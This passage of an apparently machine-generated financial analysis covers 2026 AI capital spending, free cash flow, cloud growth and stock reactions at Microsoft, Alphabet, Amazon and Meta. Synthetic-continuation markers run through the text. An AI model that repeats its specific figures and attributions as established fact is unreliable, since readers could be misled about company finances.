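The real cut came from capacity that Microsoft had arranged to rent. Some contracts for GPU capacity slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. The suppliers may be specialist AI clouds, which are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia processors. Microsoft probably treats some of these contracts as finance leases, which would explain why late delivery lowered its capex.

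Microsoft's partners turned out to be a weak point. In April, Hood had not answered a question about relying on them. Bloomberg and CNBC later reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN, a specialist AI cloud company, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue into 2027.

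Microsoft's own purchases continued to grow. About three quarters of its third-quarter capex (roughly $34 billion) went to short-lived assets, up from two thirds in the first quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Higher memory and storage costs contributed to the increase. Microsoft also began $7.4 billion of finance leases, more than in either of the previous two quarters, even though its new accounting kept some data center leases out of the figure.

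Hood expected capex of more than $50 billion in the fourth quarter. Microsoft needed to spend about $52 billion, a rise of 15%, to reach its forecast. That looks much easier than what Meta and Alphabet had to do to reach theirs.

### Free cash flow

Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September. It had been $150.6 billion over the twelve months to June. Amazon and Alphabet accounted for more than three quarters of the fall.

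Amazon's free cash flow for the twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The April forecast already implied a shortfall of about $51 billion if operating cash flow stayed constant, so the decline was predictable.

#### Alphabet

Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, down from minus $5.9 billion in the second. Capex was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the company's $42.3 billion in operating cash flow. Operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier, although operating income rose 30%, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

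Two payments explain much of the shortfall. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android operating system, and it put $3.2 billion into inventory, which Ashkenazi linked to sales of TPU systems. Without those items, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.6 billion:

42.3 + 5.2 + 3.2 − 51.4 ≈ −0.6

The fine will not recur every quarter, and Alphabet should get back the money it spent on inventory when it sells the chips. But it planned to increase capital spending by $12–22 billion from the third quarter to the fourth. Its operations would have to generate much more cash to keep the gap from widening.

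In the third quarter, Google Services' operating income was $39.2 billion, about $12 billion less than Alphabet's capex. In the first quarter, it had exceeded capex by about $5 billion.

Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter, and again bought back no stock. It probably sold the shares under the program of gradual sales it had announced in June. The total was over four times what it needed to cover the quarter's negative free cash flow, which leaves money for larger bills later.

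#### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). 杨 reported in *Meta大涨！Q3营收超预期，上调AI资本开支，拟发行无投票权新股* that this was the first negative figure since Meta went public, but that analysts had expected minus $9.4 billion.

Meta also planned to create a new class of publicly listed, non-voting shares in January 2027. It could use them to pay for investment, acquisitions and employee compensation without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

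Meta's forecast for total 2026 expenses had risen to $175–179 billion, from $162–169 billion in April. A $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health accounts for most of the increase, so higher capital spending has had only a limited effect on the year's expenses.

Microsoft was the exception, with free cash flow of $18.6 billion. Its operations generated $58 billion, and it paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Also subtracting new finance leases would reduce free cash flow to about $11 billion. Microsoft had not yet raised money in the debt markets to pay for its expansion, and Hood expected free cash flow to stay positive for the fiscal year ending in June 2027.

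### Cloud growth

Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, after growing 63% in the first. Its operating margin reached 36.2%, although some investors had worried that it had already peaked, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

Part of the growth came from selling TPU systems, which Alphabet called a "meaningful contributor". Each sale brings in revenue only once, whereas cloud customers pay for as long as they use the service. The 103% therefore overstates the growth of the rental business, by an amount Alphabet did not disclose.

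Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet had also promised up to $98.5 billion in guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centers and power equipment. In March, its data center guarantees had totaled $28.4 billion.

Azure grew 48% even though Microsoft had received less capacity than it expected. The company got more out of the machines it already had and allocated more of them to customers. In its largest regions, it also cut the time between delivery and first use of new Nvidia systems by about 20% from the previous quarter. Revenue from Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, more than tripled. Hood forecast Azure growth of 49–50% for the fourth quarter, excluding the effect of exchange rates.

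Gains like these weaken the link between a quarter's capex and its revenue. But they can't continue indefinitely, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion, almost unchanged since June.

AWS had grown by 28% in the first quarter. In October, Amazon said it believed AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double its revenue in two years. It also thought AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years, more than six times its rate in early 2026. Amazon based these projections partly on the capacity it was adding and partly on demand for both AI and its ordinary cloud services. Investors can check the projections against AWS's results, but Amazon again gave no target for profit or cash flow.

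### What the companies said about 2027

Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026 and told analysts, "We can fund this plan." When asked about the capital spending that AWS's growth would require, it described AI as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity but acknowledged that spreading the cost over 25 years would be more convenient.

Ashkenazi repeated that Alphabet's capex would "increase significantly" and promised more detail with the fourth-quarter results. Gerut and 凤凰网 give a figure of $300 billion for 2027, which would be 46–54% above the 2026 forecast. Ashkenazi's statement did not include that figure, so it may be an analysts' estimate.

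Alphabet's contracts are better evidence of its plans. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, nearly three times the total in March. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet begun. The commitments include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and some extend beyond 2031, so the total does not show how much capex to expect in 2027. But such an increase would be hard to explain if Alphabet were planning to slow its spending.

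Hood expected Microsoft's spending to accelerate between January and June 2027, when the delayed capacity would arrive and the company would buy more CPUs and GPUs. This forecast covers only half of the calendar year, and part of the increase is money that Microsoft had planned to spend in 2026.

In July, Meta had declined to give a figure for 2027. In October it said that Muse, its AI assistant, needed a great deal of compute. Meta expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to earn a profit from it once the assistant's sources of revenue were large enough. A tenfold gain might not reduce Meta's spending, because the number of users or the amount of work each gives Muse could grow just as fast.

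Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, 35–39% more than they forecast in October for 2026. Gerut reported that Otto estimates $790 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027. Otto's 2026 figure is above the top of the four companies' combined forecast, so it probably includes other companies.

### How investors reacted in October

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on October 29, erasing about $500 billion of market value. Chittum calls it the worst trading day in the company's history. In April, Alphabet's shares had risen the most among the four companies.

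Alphabet's problem was search rather than Google Cloud. Search revenue grew by 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter and below the 15% that analysts expected. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said investors feared that AI was taking business away from Google's search engine. Slower search growth makes Alphabet's building program harder to finance, even if cloud customers want all the capacity it builds.

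Luke Lango, an independent analyst, said investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. Lango reasonably dismissed the fall in net income as "accounting noise", because it came from an $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's shareholdings.

Amazon's shares fell by about 7% in late trading on October 29. Its revenue, earnings and forecast for fourth-quarter operating profit were below analysts' expectations, and its advertising business grew by a disappointing 12%.

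Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in extended trading after the company beat expectations for revenue and profit. Meta's rose 5–6% after its report, although Herrera wrote a week later that negative free cash flow had sent the shares down, so the gain may not have lasted.

Comparing the results with expectations explains these reactions better than negative free cash flow alone, since Meta's shares initially rose despite it. Meta's free cash flow was about $7 billion better than analysts had forecast. Alphabet's was about $6 billion worse than the minus $2.7 billion they had expected, even though it had spent less on capex than they predicted. Investors had already allowed for heavy spending at both companies, but they had expected Alphabet to bring in more cash.
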